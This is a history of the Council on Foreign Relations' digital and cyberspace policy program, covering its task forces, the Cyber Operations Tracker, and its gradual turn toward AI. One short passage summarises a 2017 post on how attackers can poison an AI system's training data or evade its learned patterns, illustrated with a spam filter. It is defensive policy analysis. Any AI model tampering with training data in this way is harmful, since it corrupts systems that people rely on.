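# The Council on Foreign Relations' Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program and Its Turn to AI

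## How the program was founded, 2013 to 2014

The Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program is a small research program at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US membership organization, think tank and publisher founded in 1921. Adam Segal, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, has directed it since 2014. The program first focused on cyber conflict between states and on internet governance (the rules and bodies that decide how the internet's shared systems work), and has since moved toward artificial intelligence. In June 2013, shortly before the program began, a task force whose work Segal directed published a report on the internet that is the fullest statement of the program's original ideas.

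### CFR and its think tank

A group of diplomats, financiers, generals and lawyers founded CFR after the Paris Peace Conference of 1919 because they believed Americans were poorly prepared for a larger role in world affairs. The Council on Foreign Relations' brochure *About CFR* (April 2015) lists nearly 4,900 members, about 300 staff, an annual budget of roughly $63.3 million and an endowment of over $375 million. CFR publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs* and holds close to a thousand events a year for its members. Its think tank, the David Rockefeller Studies Program, had more than seventy full-time, part-time and visiting researchers, whom CFR calls fellows. Some of them work in centers or programs that focus on one subject, including Segal's. The brochure describes his program in a single sentence, as encouraging exchanges between the public and private sectors to shape US policy and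 the emerging rules and norms of cyberspace.

CFR takes no institutional positions on policy. Fellows publish under their own names and may contradict one another, so a paper from the program presents the views of Segal or a colleague, not of CFR. Since 1995, CFR has also sponsored Independent Task Forces. For each one, it convenes a group of experts, usually with two prominent chairs and a CFR fellow as project director. The group deliberates in private and writes a consensus report for which its members alone are responsible, according to CFR's *Annual Report 2014*. Members who sign the report endorse its general thrust, though not necessarily every finding or recommendation.

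The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) gets its money from dues, gifts, foundation and corporate grants, its endowment and its magazine. In CFR's *2015 Annual Report*, co-chairs Carla Hills and Robert Rubin wrote that it accepts no funding from governments, including the U.S. government. This is slightly oversimplified, because CFR's *2013–2014 Donor Listing* includes the Korea Foundation and the Japan Foundation Center for Global Partnership, which both belong to public bodies attached to their countries' foreign ministries.

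Corporate funders have the more obvious interest in a program on digital policy. CFR had more than 160 corporate members in 2015, including Google and Facebook, and members receive briefings from its fellows. In the year to June 2015, Segal spoke on cybersecurity in a breakfast series for senior executives. He also appeared at the annual corporate conference with Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, in a session on emerging technologies and cyber governance. The program's subjects bear on these companies' business, but none of this is evidence that they steered anyone's conclusions.

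### Segal before the program

Segal specialized in China before he turned to the internet. In his 2015 curriculum vitae, he lists a doctorate in government from Cornell (2000) and stays as a visiting researcher in Shanghai and at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 1996 and 1997. From 1999 to 2001 he was an arms control analyst on the China project of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group. CFR appointed him a fellow in Asia studies in 2001 and senior fellow for China studies in 2003.

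Both books Segal had published by 2014 are about innovation. *Digital Dragon* (2003) covers high-technology companies in China, and *Advantage* (2011) covers how American innovation could withstand Asian competition. His publication list has no title on cybersecurity before 2010. In January of that year Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems, and Segal published "The Chinese Internet Century" two weeks later. From then on he wrote about Chinese hacking and espionage every year, and in 2011 he testified to a House subcommittee on innovation, espionage and Chinese technology policy. This background mattered for what the program became, because its director already studied how states acquire technology and came to hacking as one of the ways they did it.

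### The 2013 task force

The Independent Task Force on US policy in the digital age met over a year with support from the Markle Foundation. Its chairs were John Negroponte, a former director of national intelligence, and Samuel Palmisano, a former chief executive of IBM. The Council on Foreign Relations' summary, *Defending an Open, Global, Secure, and Resilient Internet*, lists 27 people, including some from Google, Facebook, Microsoft, AOL, Intel and AT&T, several academics, and Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA).

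CFR launched the report on June 6, 2013, the day before President Obama met China's president, Xi Jinping, in California. The task force thought a growing number of smaller attacks, which would steal valuable data and erode trust in the internet, was more likely than a sudden attack that would cripple the United States. At the launch event, Segal said that only a few states, probably including Russia, China and Israel, could deliver a disabling strike, and that deterrence would probably hold them back unless a military crisis was already under way. He worried more about attacks like the one on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which had ruined 30,000 computers, because the tools for such attacks were for sale on a growing black market. He called estimates of the cost of data theft "completely soft." The task force used a figure of $150 billion, and another commission used $300 billion.

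The task force was equally concerned that many governments were citing cyberattacks as a reason to block and filter what their citizens could read. It feared that the global internet would fragment into national or regional parts with different rules and access, and it thought Washington was running out of time to prevent this.

Its recommendations covered alliances, trade, governance and security. The members wanted the United States to build a cyber alliance of like-minded governments, companies and civil society groups committed to free expression and free markets, and to guarantee the free flow of data across borders in future trade agreements. Negroponte added at the launch that hacking and intellectual property theft should become a standard subject of trade talks, because access to the American market gave Washington leverage. On security, the members wanted offensive capabilities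 to deter attackers or impose costs on them, a counterespionage program to protect US industry, and a law that would let companies and the government share information about attacks quickly. They asked for stronger privacy protections than those in the bill then before Congress.

The task force defended the multistakeholder model of internet governance, in which companies, civil society and technical experts share decisions with governments. Governments were divided over this model, and at a conference in Dubai in late 2012 a majority of countries had backed new telecommunications rules that the United States rejected. The task force's practical proposals were modest: more American support for the committee through which governments advise ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, and more money for the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum.

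CFR mentions no formal dissents in its summary, but the members were divided over whether Washington needed a cyber "czar." Segal recalled that at one point 19 federal agencies had been dealing with 24 international organizations on cyber issues, yet many members liked a decentralized process that matched the internet. Negroponte was wary of czars and preferred to build expertise in every department. The chairs also differed in emphasis on internet governance. Palmisano said that the engineers' informal way of running the internet was no longer sufficient because the network now affected too much of society. Negroponte conceded that some regulation might be necessary but wanted as little as possible.

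The sharpest criticism came from the Internet Governance Project, an academic group that shared the task force's goal and favors bottom-up governance. Its review, published that same month, found the report well-intentioned but lacking new ideas. Its strongest objection was that the task force opposed state control of the internet yet proposed strengthening the governments' committee inside ICANN, the one body that was supposed to limit states' influence. The group also objected that the task force had not addressed a conflict in American trade policy. The United States used trade agreements to export its copyright and patent rules, which turned civil society groups and many emerging economies against the same agreements that were supposed to keep data moving. The group wanted intellectual property rules separated from the effort to protect data flows, whereas Negroponte proposed putting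 intellectual property theft into every trade negotiation. Theft by hacking is a narrower matter than copyright law, so the two positions could in principle be reconciled, but the group had identified a real drawback.

### The Snowden disclosures

The launch was badly timed. The evening before, on June 5, the *Guardian* published the first story based on documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. On June 6, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* revealed PRISM, a program through which the NSA obtained data from American internet companies. The companies listed included Microsoft, Google, Facebook and AOL, which all had someone on the task force. The panel discussion at the launch dealt with Chinese hacking and hardly touched on American surveillance.

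The disclosures made the task force's fear of fragmentation more plausible, because governments that wanted to wall off their networks now had a better argument for doing so. But they weakened the case for its remedy, an alliance of countries for an open internet under American leadership. The task force had itself warned that whenever the United States restricted cyberspace against its own principles, it gave other states an excuse to do the same. Within weeks, the Internet Governance Project pointed to a consequence for trade. It asked which European would now sign a "safe harbor" agreement, the kind of arrangement that lets American companies handle Europeans' personal data, and thought the idea was probably dead. The existing Safe Harbor arrangement lasted until October 2015, when the EU's highest court struck it down in a case that grew out of Snowden's revelations.

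The report's central hope lasted somewhat longer at CFR, until another task force gave it up in 2022. *CFR Task Force Calls for a New Foreign Policy for a More Dangerous Cyberspace* opens with that task force's conclusion that the era of the global internet was over.

### When the program began

CFR does not seem to have announced the program's launch, so the date has to come from circumstantial evidence. Its current website is a poor guide. Segal's *Defending an Open, Global Internet*, a post he wrote the day after the 2013 launch, now carries a byline that calls him director of the program. The same byline gives him a chair in emerging technologies that he did not yet hold, so CFR evidently prints his present title on old articles. (The site also numbers the task force report 75, where a library record made from the title page of *Defending an Open, Global, Secure, and Resilient Internet*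 (2013) has 70.)

Documents from the time suggest that the program was founded in 2014. At the launch in June 2013, CFR introduced Segal only as its senior fellow for China studies. In CFR's *2013 Annual Report*, which covers the year to that June, the co-chairs described the think tank's main programs at some length, and none of them was about cyberspace. In the same report, CFR's president, Richard Haass, named cybersecurity as one of the newer subjects on the agenda. CFR continued to work on the subject through the following winter. *Digital Policy*, CFR's list of events and publications, lists two items from December 2013, one on internet governance in developing countries and one on data protection in the United States and Europe.

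The title first appears in 2014, when Cyber Dialogue, a Canadian conference, introduced Segal as director of "CFR's Program on Digital and Cyberspace Policy." Segal also dates his directorship from 2014. In October CFR started the blog Net Politics. The program and its director appear in the body text of CFR's news release, *New Blog Net Politics Decodes Internet Governance and Cybersecurity*, so an automatic byline change could not have added them.

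No founding grant appears in the documents where one might be expected. In the web edition of the 2014 annual report, Haass mentioned internet governance as a newer focus but did not mention a new program. The donor listing for 2013–14 has separate headings for the Middle East program and the women and foreign policy program but none for cyberspace. It includes CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, among donors to the think tank as a whole but states no purpose for the gift, so there is little basis for calling it a founding grant. CFR most likely gave a name and a director to existing work sometime in 2014, well before October. The task force also appears to have led to the program, an inference well supported by their shared director and largely shared agenda.

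### Haass's comparison with nuclear weapons

In the 2015 annual report, Haass compared cyberspace to nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, as a new technology that had arrived suddenly and could do great good or great harm. He thought cyberspace was harder to deal with in some ways, because individuals and groups could take part as well as governments. He saw both as needing rules, institutions and policies to encourage desirable behavior and discourage the rest, and wrote that this was "in a nutshell" the program's objective.

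The comparison with nuclear weapons is a fair account of why rules were needed. For the strongest states it also extends to deterrence, which is the basis of Segal's argument that Russia or China would not strike out of the blue. It works much less well as a guide to what the rules could look like. Nuclear arms control depended on a small number of governments with large weapons that inspectors could count. At the 2013 launch, Palmisano had already rejected the analogy because cyber tools were too widespread and too cheap. Segal, a former arms control analyst, said there that anyone with a thumb drive basically had a weapon, and in 2011 he had co-written an article titled "Why a Cybersecurity Treaty Is a Pipe Dream." Blame for a cyberattack is also harder to assign, because hackers usually work through other people's hijacked computers.

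Haass thought the large number of actors made the task bigger. It also changes the method, because treaties with inspections are no longer an option and what remains is mostly norms, which are shared expectations about what states may do and are seldom legally binding. Norms require some agreement on what counts as bad behavior, and according to Segal, the Chinese had not yet accepted in 2013 that the existing laws of war applied in cyberspace.

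## Cyber conflict and internet governance, 2014 to 2018

The program's first public product was Net Politics, a blog Segal opened on October 21, 2014, to cover cybersecurity, digital trade, privacy and internet governance. His opening post, also titled *Net Politics*, tied these subjects to three struggles. Militaries were rushing to develop cyber weapons without any agreement on when they might use them. Companies and governments both wanted the data that phones, cars and factories produced. Nobody had settled who would govern the internet.

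People usually described that last dispute as a "digital cold war" between supporters of the multistakeholder model and states that wanted UN control. Segal thought this too simple, because many countries changed sides depending on the issue. Some developing states considered the existing bodies illegitimate but did not want to be associated with Chinese or Russian censorship. Some American allies wanted change because they feared that Washington would exploit the dominance of American companies to gather intelligence. This already complicated the 2013 task force's plan for an alliance of like-minded countries, since some of the obvious members did not fully agree on internet governance.

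The first posts covered topics such as whether the United States could hack into China's power grid, and CFR promised interviews with figures such as Eric Schmidt of Google. Segal also published a news summary, Cyber Week in Review, every Friday from late February to late May 2015. It made up 13 of the 24 items that CFR's archive lists under his name for those weeks.

Guest authors wrote much of the coverage of internet governance. In the autumn of 2015 they wrote about a UN review of internet policy, African governments' discomfort with the multistakeholder model, and the argument over how much power governments should have in ICANN. The United States was then preparing to give up its oversight of the domain name system. "We Are Protecting the Internet, Not Giving It to the United Nations," a guest post from September 2016, defended that plan.

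In April 2015 the program added Cyber Briefs, short memos with concrete recommendations. Segal planned to publish them every two months, according to *Launch of the Cyber Brief Series*. Later briefs covered the government's technology suppliers, privacy software that ordinary people could use, digital trade under NAFTA, and American data protection law.

### Farrell's brief on norms

Henry Farrell, a political scientist at George Washington University, wrote the first brief, *Promoting Norms for Cyberspace* (Farrell 2015). It noted that, unusually, military leaders were asking for norms rather than weapons, including the admiral in charge of both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Farrell agreed with them because he thought the alternatives were worse. Besides the familiar problems of verifying treaties and identifying attackers, complex systems are hard to defend fully, and victims may not know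 they were attacked.

He expected norms to work slowly. Over time they might make some attacks unacceptable and lead other states to treat a breach as a threat to themselves. His model was the norm against using nuclear weapons, which had grown since the 1950s. The parallel is imperfect, because a state can break a cyber norm in secret.

Washington had made some early progress in getting other governments to recognize that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace and that human rights apply online. But democracies and authoritarian states disagreed about what security meant and whether an open internet was desirable, so Farrell considered an effective global treaty impossible. That disagreement predated the Snowden disclosures, but the disclosures made it harder for the United States to persuade the states between the two camps, which now had more reason to think it supported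 openness only where doing so served American interests.

The disclosures also drove away Washington's informal allies. Technology companies and activists had often sought the same outcomes as American diplomats. The companies wanted little government interference, while the activists wanted less surveillance and trusted the United States slightly more than other countries. Both groups then learned that the NSA had been collecting data on a massive scale and weakening encryption standards while those diplomats promoted a free internet.

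Farrell's main example was the 2014 hack of Sony. The United States accused North Korea and announced sanctions, but only a few states criticized Pyongyang, many did not believe the accusation, and technical experts politely questioned the FBI's evidence. These reactions support his argument less than he suggested. Governments had other reasons to stay out of the quarrel, and experts could find the published evidence thin whatever they thought of the NSA.

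He made three recommendations:

- **Limit American spying.** Intelligence officials should stop treating an operation as acceptable because lawyers, sometimes relying on strained and secret interpretations, had found it legal. They should weigh it against the damage it would do to the norms the United States wanted others to follow.
- **Publish better evidence.** Governments that accuse others should show more of what they know, even at the cost of valuable intelligence sources. Farrell proposed an informal panel drawn from the world's computer emergency response teams, which would review the victim's evidence and let the accused state answer it.
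- **Let others lead.** The Netherlands, Microsoft and civil liberties groups could promote norms with more credibility, and Washington should accept this even when the results went against its interests.

The difficulty with all three is that the intelligence agencies would lose operations and sources immediately, in exchange for norms that might take decades to form, if they formed at all.

Later events supported Farrell's argument only in part. In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal commercial secrets, a norm that Farrell had thought was having little success. Washington got this promise after threatening sanctions, without first repairing its reputation. In June 2017, however, UN talks on cyber norms ended in deadlock, as Segal reported on Net Politics. The deadlock fits Farrell's point about incompatible values at least as well as his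 point about Snowden.

### The first fellows

David Fidler, a law professor at Indiana University, was one of two fellows who joined Segal in early 2015. He came in February to write about how international law applies to cyberspace. Segal wrote in *David Fidler Joins the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program* that Fidler had advised the World Bank, the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Fidler's posts tended to test rules against specific cases. After a collision involving the destroyer USS John S. McCain in August 2017, he asked what cyber norms would imply if hackers had caused it. He also wrote a Cyber Brief on protecting elections.

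Robert Knake, who joined in March, had been director for cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council from 2011 to 2015. Segal recounted in *Robert Knake Joins the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program* that Knake had worked there on the executive order that led to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing security risks for companies that run critical infrastructure. During an earlier period at CFR, Knake had written a report on internet governance. His posts were mostly about what companies and regulators should do. In September 2017, for instance, he proposed treating data leaks like oil spills.

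Former senator John D. Rockefeller IV also became a CFR fellow that year, covering Japan, East Asia and cybersecurity. CFR's annual report lists him among its new fellows but does not place him in Segal's program.

The regular staff remained small, and the blog depended on outside writers. Of fifteen Net Politics posts that CFR lists from mid-August to mid-October 2017, guests wrote eight, Fidler and Knake three each, and Segal one.

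### *The Hacked World Order*

Segal's main work of these years was the book *The Hacked World Order* (2016), which argued that states had visibly taken back control of cyberspace between June 2012 and June 2013, a period he called "Year Zero." It began when American officials leaked details of the operation behind Stuxnet, malicious software that had wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Attacks on American banks and on Saudi Aramco followed, and US officials blamed Iran for both. Mandiant, a private security company, publicly named a Chinese military unit as the source of hacking against the *New York Times* and others. The year ended with Snowden's leaks. During that period, Segal himself received emails about twice a month that appeared to come from his boss, Richard Haass, but probably came from hackers in China.

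As in 2013, he did not expect a crippling attack, and he noted that nobody had yet died directly from a cyberattack. He now worried about instability. A cyber weapon may stop working once an opponent has seen it and repaired the flaw, so a government in a crisis has a reason to use it early. A defender who finds an intruder in an oil company's network may be unable to tell theft from preparation for sabotage. A government that blames the wrong country may retaliate against it.

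Segal was more confident than Farrell about identifying attackers. He thought American officials had good grounds for blaming North Korea for the Sony hack, because they had forensic work from companies as well as the NSA's access to foreign networks. The two positions are compatible, since an agency can know who carried out an attack and still be unable to convince others without revealing how it knows.

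The book's other main argument was that a country's power in cyberspace depends on how well its government works with private firms, which own most of the networks that states attack and defend. After the Snowden disclosures, American technology companies had commercial reasons to keep their distance from Washington. In CFR's *U.S. Influence Over Cyberspace Is Eroding* (2016), which announced the book, Segal set out three aims for the United States: better defenses at home, closer cooperation with technology firms, and a coalition of friendly countries that wanted a free and open internet. He also wrote that the country had to prepare for "a highly contested, nationally divided cyberspace." The idea of a coalition came from the 2013 task force, which meant it to prevent fragmentation, but Segal now thought fragmentation was the more likely outcome.

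Farrell reviewed the book for the national security website Lawfare in March 2016. In *A Review of Adam Segal's The Hacked World Order*, he called it "by far the best" of many recent books on cybersecurity. He praised Segal for describing American mistakes and for showing how commercial ties complicate contests between great powers. He was less convinced by the remedies, which he expected many readers to find unambitious. He thought the United States could do little to reassure other democracies about surveillance unless it rethought how civil liberties should apply across borders. Farrell was not a complete outsider, since he had written for Segal's program a year earlier, though his doubts about the book are specific.

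A later reviewer, Jeffrey I., was more distant from the program. A consultant supporting the NSA, he recommended Segal's book as an introduction for intelligence officers in the December 2018 issue of the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He noted that Segal seemed to have taken his assessments of American capabilities largely from press accounts of the Snowden leaks. Any outside scholar would have had the same problem, and it recurred in the program's next large project.

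### The Cyber Operations Tracker

In the book, Segal had treated high and growing levels of attack as perhaps the clearest evidence that attackers felt safe from punishment. He was more careful by November 2017, when the program launched a public database called the Cyber Operations Tracker. In *Tracking State-Sponsored Cyber Operations*, he wrote that it was difficult to know whether states were attacking more or companies and governments were noticing more of the attacks. The names for hacking groups were also confusing, and he listed nine in use for whoever had hacked the Democratic National Committee.

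The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker* lists publicly known incidents since 2005 that have a suspected link to a state. It covers denial-of-service attacks (which flood a website with traffic until it fails), espionage, defacement, destruction of data, sabotage, and doxing (publishing private information to do harm). The staff began with existing lists, including those of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the Russian security company Kaspersky. They added press reports, company research and government statements, and they accept suggestions from the public. They leave out independent activists because reporting on them is less reliable.

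Segal counted almost two hundred entries in the Cyber Operations Tracker at launch, including both incidents and hacking groups. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Tracker Documents Rise in States Sponsoring Cyberattacks* gave nearly two hundred incidents and more than fifty profiles of groups, so the number of incidents is uncertain. Sixteen countries were suspected of sponsoring cyberattacks. Three months later, Segal and Grigsby's *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker* raised the number of countries to eighteen, and the tracker's page now gives thirty-four.

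The annual counts rose too. Segal and Alex Grigsby, the program's assistant director, recorded 28 operations for 2017, of which 20 were espionage. The count was 76 for 2019, according to CFR, and nearly twice that for 2022, according to Hoaxlines' *CFR Cyber Operations Tracker lists 147 operations for 2022*. This doesn't settle Segal's question of whether attacks were increasing, because better detection, more willing accusers or more diligent staff would also raise the counts. The entries also differ greatly in size. One covers 131 victims in thirty organizations, while others concern a single company.

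The tracker is better evidence about accusations. Segal found that governments rarely blamed one another in public before 2014, but did so much more often from about the time the United States indicted five Chinese military officers that year. There were seven cases in 2017. This was the naming and shaming that Farrell had discussed. However, the tracker records accusations and reports without testing them, so it does not substitute for the panel he proposed.

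CFR acknowledges that the database's main bias comes from its staff's reliance on English-language sources, which leads them to over-report attacks on countries where English is widely spoken. Most victims in the database are in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and India. The bias probably also distorts the list of attackers. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea account for 77 percent of suspected operations, and Western companies and governments have the most reason to expose hacking by these states. American or British spying in Beijing or Tehran is less likely to reach an English-language report, though Kaspersky's research corrects for this a little. The 77 percent therefore covers only operations that have become public, and the four countries' share of all operations could be considerably lower.

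Further gaps arise because intelligence agencies and security firms keep much of what they know secret, and because first reports can be wrong. In 2015 a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate took the French channel TV5 Monde off the air, and evidence that French intelligence suspected Russia emerged only months later. The rule that an entry needs a suspected state sponsor also excludes attacks that nobody has yet explained. EuRepoC, a comparable European database, has included attacks on critical infrastructure since February 2023 regardless of who was responsible, but it too depends on public reports.

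CFR still promises quarterly updates on the tracker's page, but it has fallen far behind. Kat Duffy, a senior fellow, later took charge of the tracker. The most recent update appears to be the Council on Foreign Relations' *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker* (2025), which came out that February and covered April to June 2024. A research associate and an intern oversaw the data collection. CFR moved the entries to a new website in October 2025 and edited a few old ones in July 2026, but neither change extended the coverage.

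### First writing on AI

AI was a marginal subject for the program in these years. The earliest Net Politics post about it, by an intern named Christopher Zheng, seems to date from August 28, 2017, almost three years after the blog began. It was the only one of the fifteen posts from that late summer and autumn with AI in its title. The others dealt with disinformation, data breaches, Russian influence and cyber norms.

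In *The Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities to Artificial Intelligence*, Zheng mentioned a recent quarrel between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg over whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but focused on how hackers could compromise an AI system. They could tamper with its training data, which might do serious harm in medicine or finance, or work out which patterns it relied on and evade them. A spam filter that has learned to associate the phrase "free sample" with spam will let more spam through if someone disrupts that association. Zheng recommended wider encryption, rewards for people who report software flaws, and more federal research money. Encryption protects stored data from tampering, but it does not help if the data was false when it was collected.

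Interest in AI at CFR extended beyond Segal's program. *A Sputnik Moment for Artificial Intelligence Geopolitics*, by Evanoff and Megan Roberts, discussed competition between states and appeared on a blog outside the program. Roberts worked in CFR's program on international institutions. On December 17, 2018, Net Politics published a guest post on a similar theme, about China's AI exports to Africa and whether they would spread repression. This subject was much closer to what Segal had studied before he turned to the internet than spam filters were.

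## From cyberspace to emerging technology, 2019 to 2024

Segal's title changed before most of the program's subjects did. In 2016 CFR set up a chair for the study of how cyber and other emerging technologies affect American security, according to its *Ira A. Lipman Chair in Emerging Technologies and National Security*. CFR usually uses "emerging technologies" to mean new fields with economic and military weight, such as AI, advanced chips and quantum computing. Ira Lipman, a longtime CFR member who had founded Guardsmark, a large private security company, funded the chair. CFR still called Segal its senior fellow for China studies when it announced the chair. He held the chair by September 2019 and probably from the start, since the announcement named him.

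The new title suited his old interest in innovation, and his next large project returned to it.

### The 2019 task force on innovation

CFR released its task force report, *Innovation and National Security*, on September 18, 2019, the date on the news release, *Absent a New National Strategy, the U.S. Risks Losing Its Edge* (2019). James Manyika, chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute, and William McRaven, a retired admiral who had led US Special Operations Command, chaired the task force. Segal directed it and wrote the report, with help from two research associates in his program. The 20 members included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the president of MIT, and several venture capitalists.

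The task force argued that the United States still led the world in technology but was neglecting the public research behind its lead. Touch screens, GPS and much of the internet had come out of Defense Department research. Federal spending on research and development had peaked at 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 and fallen to about 0.7 percent by 2018, though Haass's foreword puts the peak above 2 percent, in the 1970s. Companies had raised their spending from $70 billion in 1980 to $300 billion in 2016. The task force did not think this made up for the federal decline, because companies invest mostly in products they can soon sell, while the benefits of basic science are uncertain and spread to everyone.

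The task force mainly recommended raising federal spending on research and development to 1.1 percent of GDP, or from $146 billion to about $230 billion a year. It also wanted up to $20 billion a year for universities, for five years. Its argument is most convincing for basic research, but the 1.1 percent target also covers development, so a government could achieve most of the increase by building prototypes for the Pentagon. The task force partly addressed this by separately asking agencies to restore their basic research budgets. Several members worked for universities, start-ups or investors that stood to gain from the proposals. The task force's case may still be right, but few members had much reason to argue against it.

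The task force also proposed 25,000 undergraduate scholarships and 5,000 graduate fellowships in science and engineering, and permanent residence for foreigners who earn advanced degrees in those fields in the United States. It wanted federal agencies and the armed services to set aside 0.5 to 1 percent of their budgets for adopting new technology quickly. The Pentagon could take two years to award a contract, while investors expected most start-ups to earn revenue within eighteen months.

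### China and AI in the 2019 report

China spent $254 billion on research and development in 2017, about half the American total, or 88 percent of it when adjusted for purchasing power. The task force expected China to become the largest spender sometime after 2030. It also saw weaknesses in the Chinese system, including plagiarism, wasteful industrial policy and a small share of spending on basic research (5 percent, against 17 percent in the United States).

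It argued that "slowing China down is not as effective as outpacing it." The members supported the Trump administration's pressure on China over hacking and stolen intellectual property, and its decision to keep the telecommunications company Huawei out of American networks. But they considered the ban on selling American components to Huawei too blunt, because it cost American firms business and gave China a reason to make its own chips. They wanted export controls to be narrow, to exempt basic research, and to have the support of allies whose companies could otherwise take over the lost sales. They cited space technology as an example. The United States had restricted sales to China for three decades, yet China became a space power while the American share of the commercial satellite industry fell from 83 percent in 1999 to 40 percent in 2018. These figures alone do not show how much of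 the American decline the controls caused.

The task force devoted a separate finding and several pages of recommendations to AI. It judged that the United States was ahead, with the best research, specialized chips and talent, but that others were catching up. Much of its evidence consisted of counts, including counts of papers, which are a poor measure of who has the best systems. China had passed the United States in the volume of AI research in 2014, and its share of the papers accepted at one major conference rose from 10 percent in 2012 to 23 percent in 2017.

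The members also thought China had an advantage in data, because its government could combine health, industrial and internet records. They proposed that Washington release more of its own data in machine-readable formats, with privacy protections, and consider a national database for security problems. They wanted more money for AI research, public funding for early work on AI hardware, and separate AI plans for fields such as medicine and manufacturing. President Trump had told agencies to prioritize AI in his American AI Initiative of February 2019, but the initiative provided no new funds, so agencies would have to take the money from other research.

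In the report, the task force presented AI almost entirely as a source of national strength. It discussed lost jobs and privacy, but not how to keep advanced AI systems under control. It suggested a technology alliance of ten to fifteen countries, including Japan, Germany, India and Israel, to coordinate export controls and develop norms for cyberspace and AI governance. It left the content of those norms to the alliance.

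Six members signed additional views, none of which rejected the main argument. DJ Patil, a former US chief data scientist, asked for more money for the national laboratories. Raj Shah, who had run the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, wanted to reopen military bases near Boston and San Francisco to put soldiers close to engineers. The economist Laura Tyson came closest to changing the emphasis. She wanted a new national research effort to focus mainly on climate change and to include China.

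### The 2022 task force on cyberspace

Segal's next task force returned to the program's original subject. Robert Knake, the program's former White House official, started the project, and Segal took over after Knake went back to government. Nathaniel Fick, then at the software company Elastic, and Jami Miscik of Kissinger Associates led the 25 members. The task force's report, *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* (July 2022), declared that "the era of the global internet is over" and that Washington could not stop or reverse the internet's fragmentation.

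The task force pointed to Chinese censorship, Russia's blocking of Facebook after it invaded Ukraine, and laws in many countries that require companies to store data domestically. Democracies had contributed as well. India had shut down the internet as many as 164 times in 2019 and 2020, and European leaders wanted to depend less on American technology. The task force acknowledged that the Snowden disclosures had added to European suspicion.

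The strategy it proposed has three parts:

- **A coalition built on data.** Members would let data flow among themselves under shared rules on privacy, government access and trade. They would also run a joint center against cybercrime and help poorer countries build secure networks.
- **Pressure combined with restraint.** The United States would disrupt hackers' operations more actively and punish governments that shelter criminals, but would publicly rule out destructive attacks on elections and the financial system. It would also seek an agreement with China and Russia to keep hackers away from the systems that control nuclear weapons.
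- **Reform at home.** Washington would treat digital competition as a main part of national security, give internet providers incentives to remove malicious traffic, and train more diplomats in technology.

Compared with 2013, the change in purpose is larger than the change in methods.

| Subject | 2013 task force | 2022 task force |
|---|---|---|
| The global internet | Under threat, but Washington could still preserve it | Over, with no prospect of reversal |
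| Partners | Governments, companies and civil society groups committed to free expression and free markets | Countries that accept rules for trusted data flows, with no test of democracy |
| Trade | Free flow of data in all future agreements | A digital trade agreement among partners, with privacy rules that work alongside Europe's |
| Cyberattacks | Offensive capabilities to deter attackers or impose costs | Constant disruption of attackers, with some targets off limits |
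| Internet governance | More support for the governments' committee at ICANN and for the Internet Governance Forum | No recommendation on either body |
| Domestic policy | A law on sharing information about attacks, with stronger privacy protections | A comprehensive privacy law and a larger place for digital competition in national strategy |

The coalition's intended purpose shrank from keeping the internet whole in 2013 to preserving a usable part of it by 2022. Segal had already moved in this direction in 2016, when he told Americans to prepare for a nationally divided cyberspace. The third part of the strategy is the least new, because the 2013 task force had also concluded that "digital foreign policy must begin with domestic policy," as quoted in Infowarrior's *CFR Report*, a mailing-list post. Nine years later Congress had still not passed a national privacy law.

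The 2022 task force dropped democracy as the test for membership because it wanted a larger group. In April 2022 the United States and 61 partners had signed a Declaration for the Future of the Internet, but Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa had stayed out. The task force hoped that access to a large digital market would attract countries that a statement of principles had not. This depended on Washington returning to the kind of trade agreement it had avoided since leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017.

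### What the task force thought of norms

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' 2013 summary of the plan, the hoped-for coalition was also meant to accept rules for cyber warfare. The 2022 task force expected less, finding norms "more useful in binding friends together than in constraining adversaries."

The task force had good reasons for this. In 2015 a UN group that included Russia and China agreed on norms against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime, but hackers whom the task force linked to Russia hit Kyiv's power grid that year and the next. In September 2015 Xi and Obama promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and the promise seemed to work for about a year. The security company FireEye counted sixty break-ins in February 2013 by the Chinese groups it tracked, and fewer than ten in May 2016. But those figures start two and a half years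 before the agreement, so some of the fall may have come before it. By December 2018, American prosecutors were charging hackers tied to China's Ministry of State Security with breaking into more than 45 technology companies.

The task force admitted that Washington had confused matters by imposing sanctions on Russia over SolarWinds, a breach of government and company networks through a software supplier, even though American spies would also consider most of the likely targets legitimate. Henry Farrell had argued in the program's first brief that the United States should limit its own spying to gain credibility. The task force also wanted American restraint, but mainly for attacks serious enough to count as armed force. Below that level, where most operations take place, it wanted the United States to become more aggressive.

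### AI in the 2022 report

AI received less attention than it had three years earlier. It was the subject of one of the twelve main findings and shared one of the sixteen main recommendations with chips and quantum computing. The program's move toward AI was therefore uneven, and depended a good deal on whether Segal was working on innovation or cyber conflict.

The task force found that AI and other new technologies "will increase strategic instability." Attackers could use AI to write more convincing fraudulent emails and produce malicious software that changes into thousands of forms. Defenders could use it to detect intruders and find flaws sooner. The task force did not know which side would gain more, but expected both to automate, which would leave officials with less control over operations. The quoted finding is a heading, and it is firmer than the text under it, where automation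 only "could" have these effects.

In recommendations published four months before ChatGPT's release, the task force wanted the United States to keep its lead by testing military AI jointly with Britain and Australia and holding a cybersecurity contest for universities and companies in Australia, India and Japan. The contest would be modeled on a 2016 Pentagon competition won by Mayhem, a machine that automatically found, repaired and exploited software flaws.

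### Objections to the 2022 report

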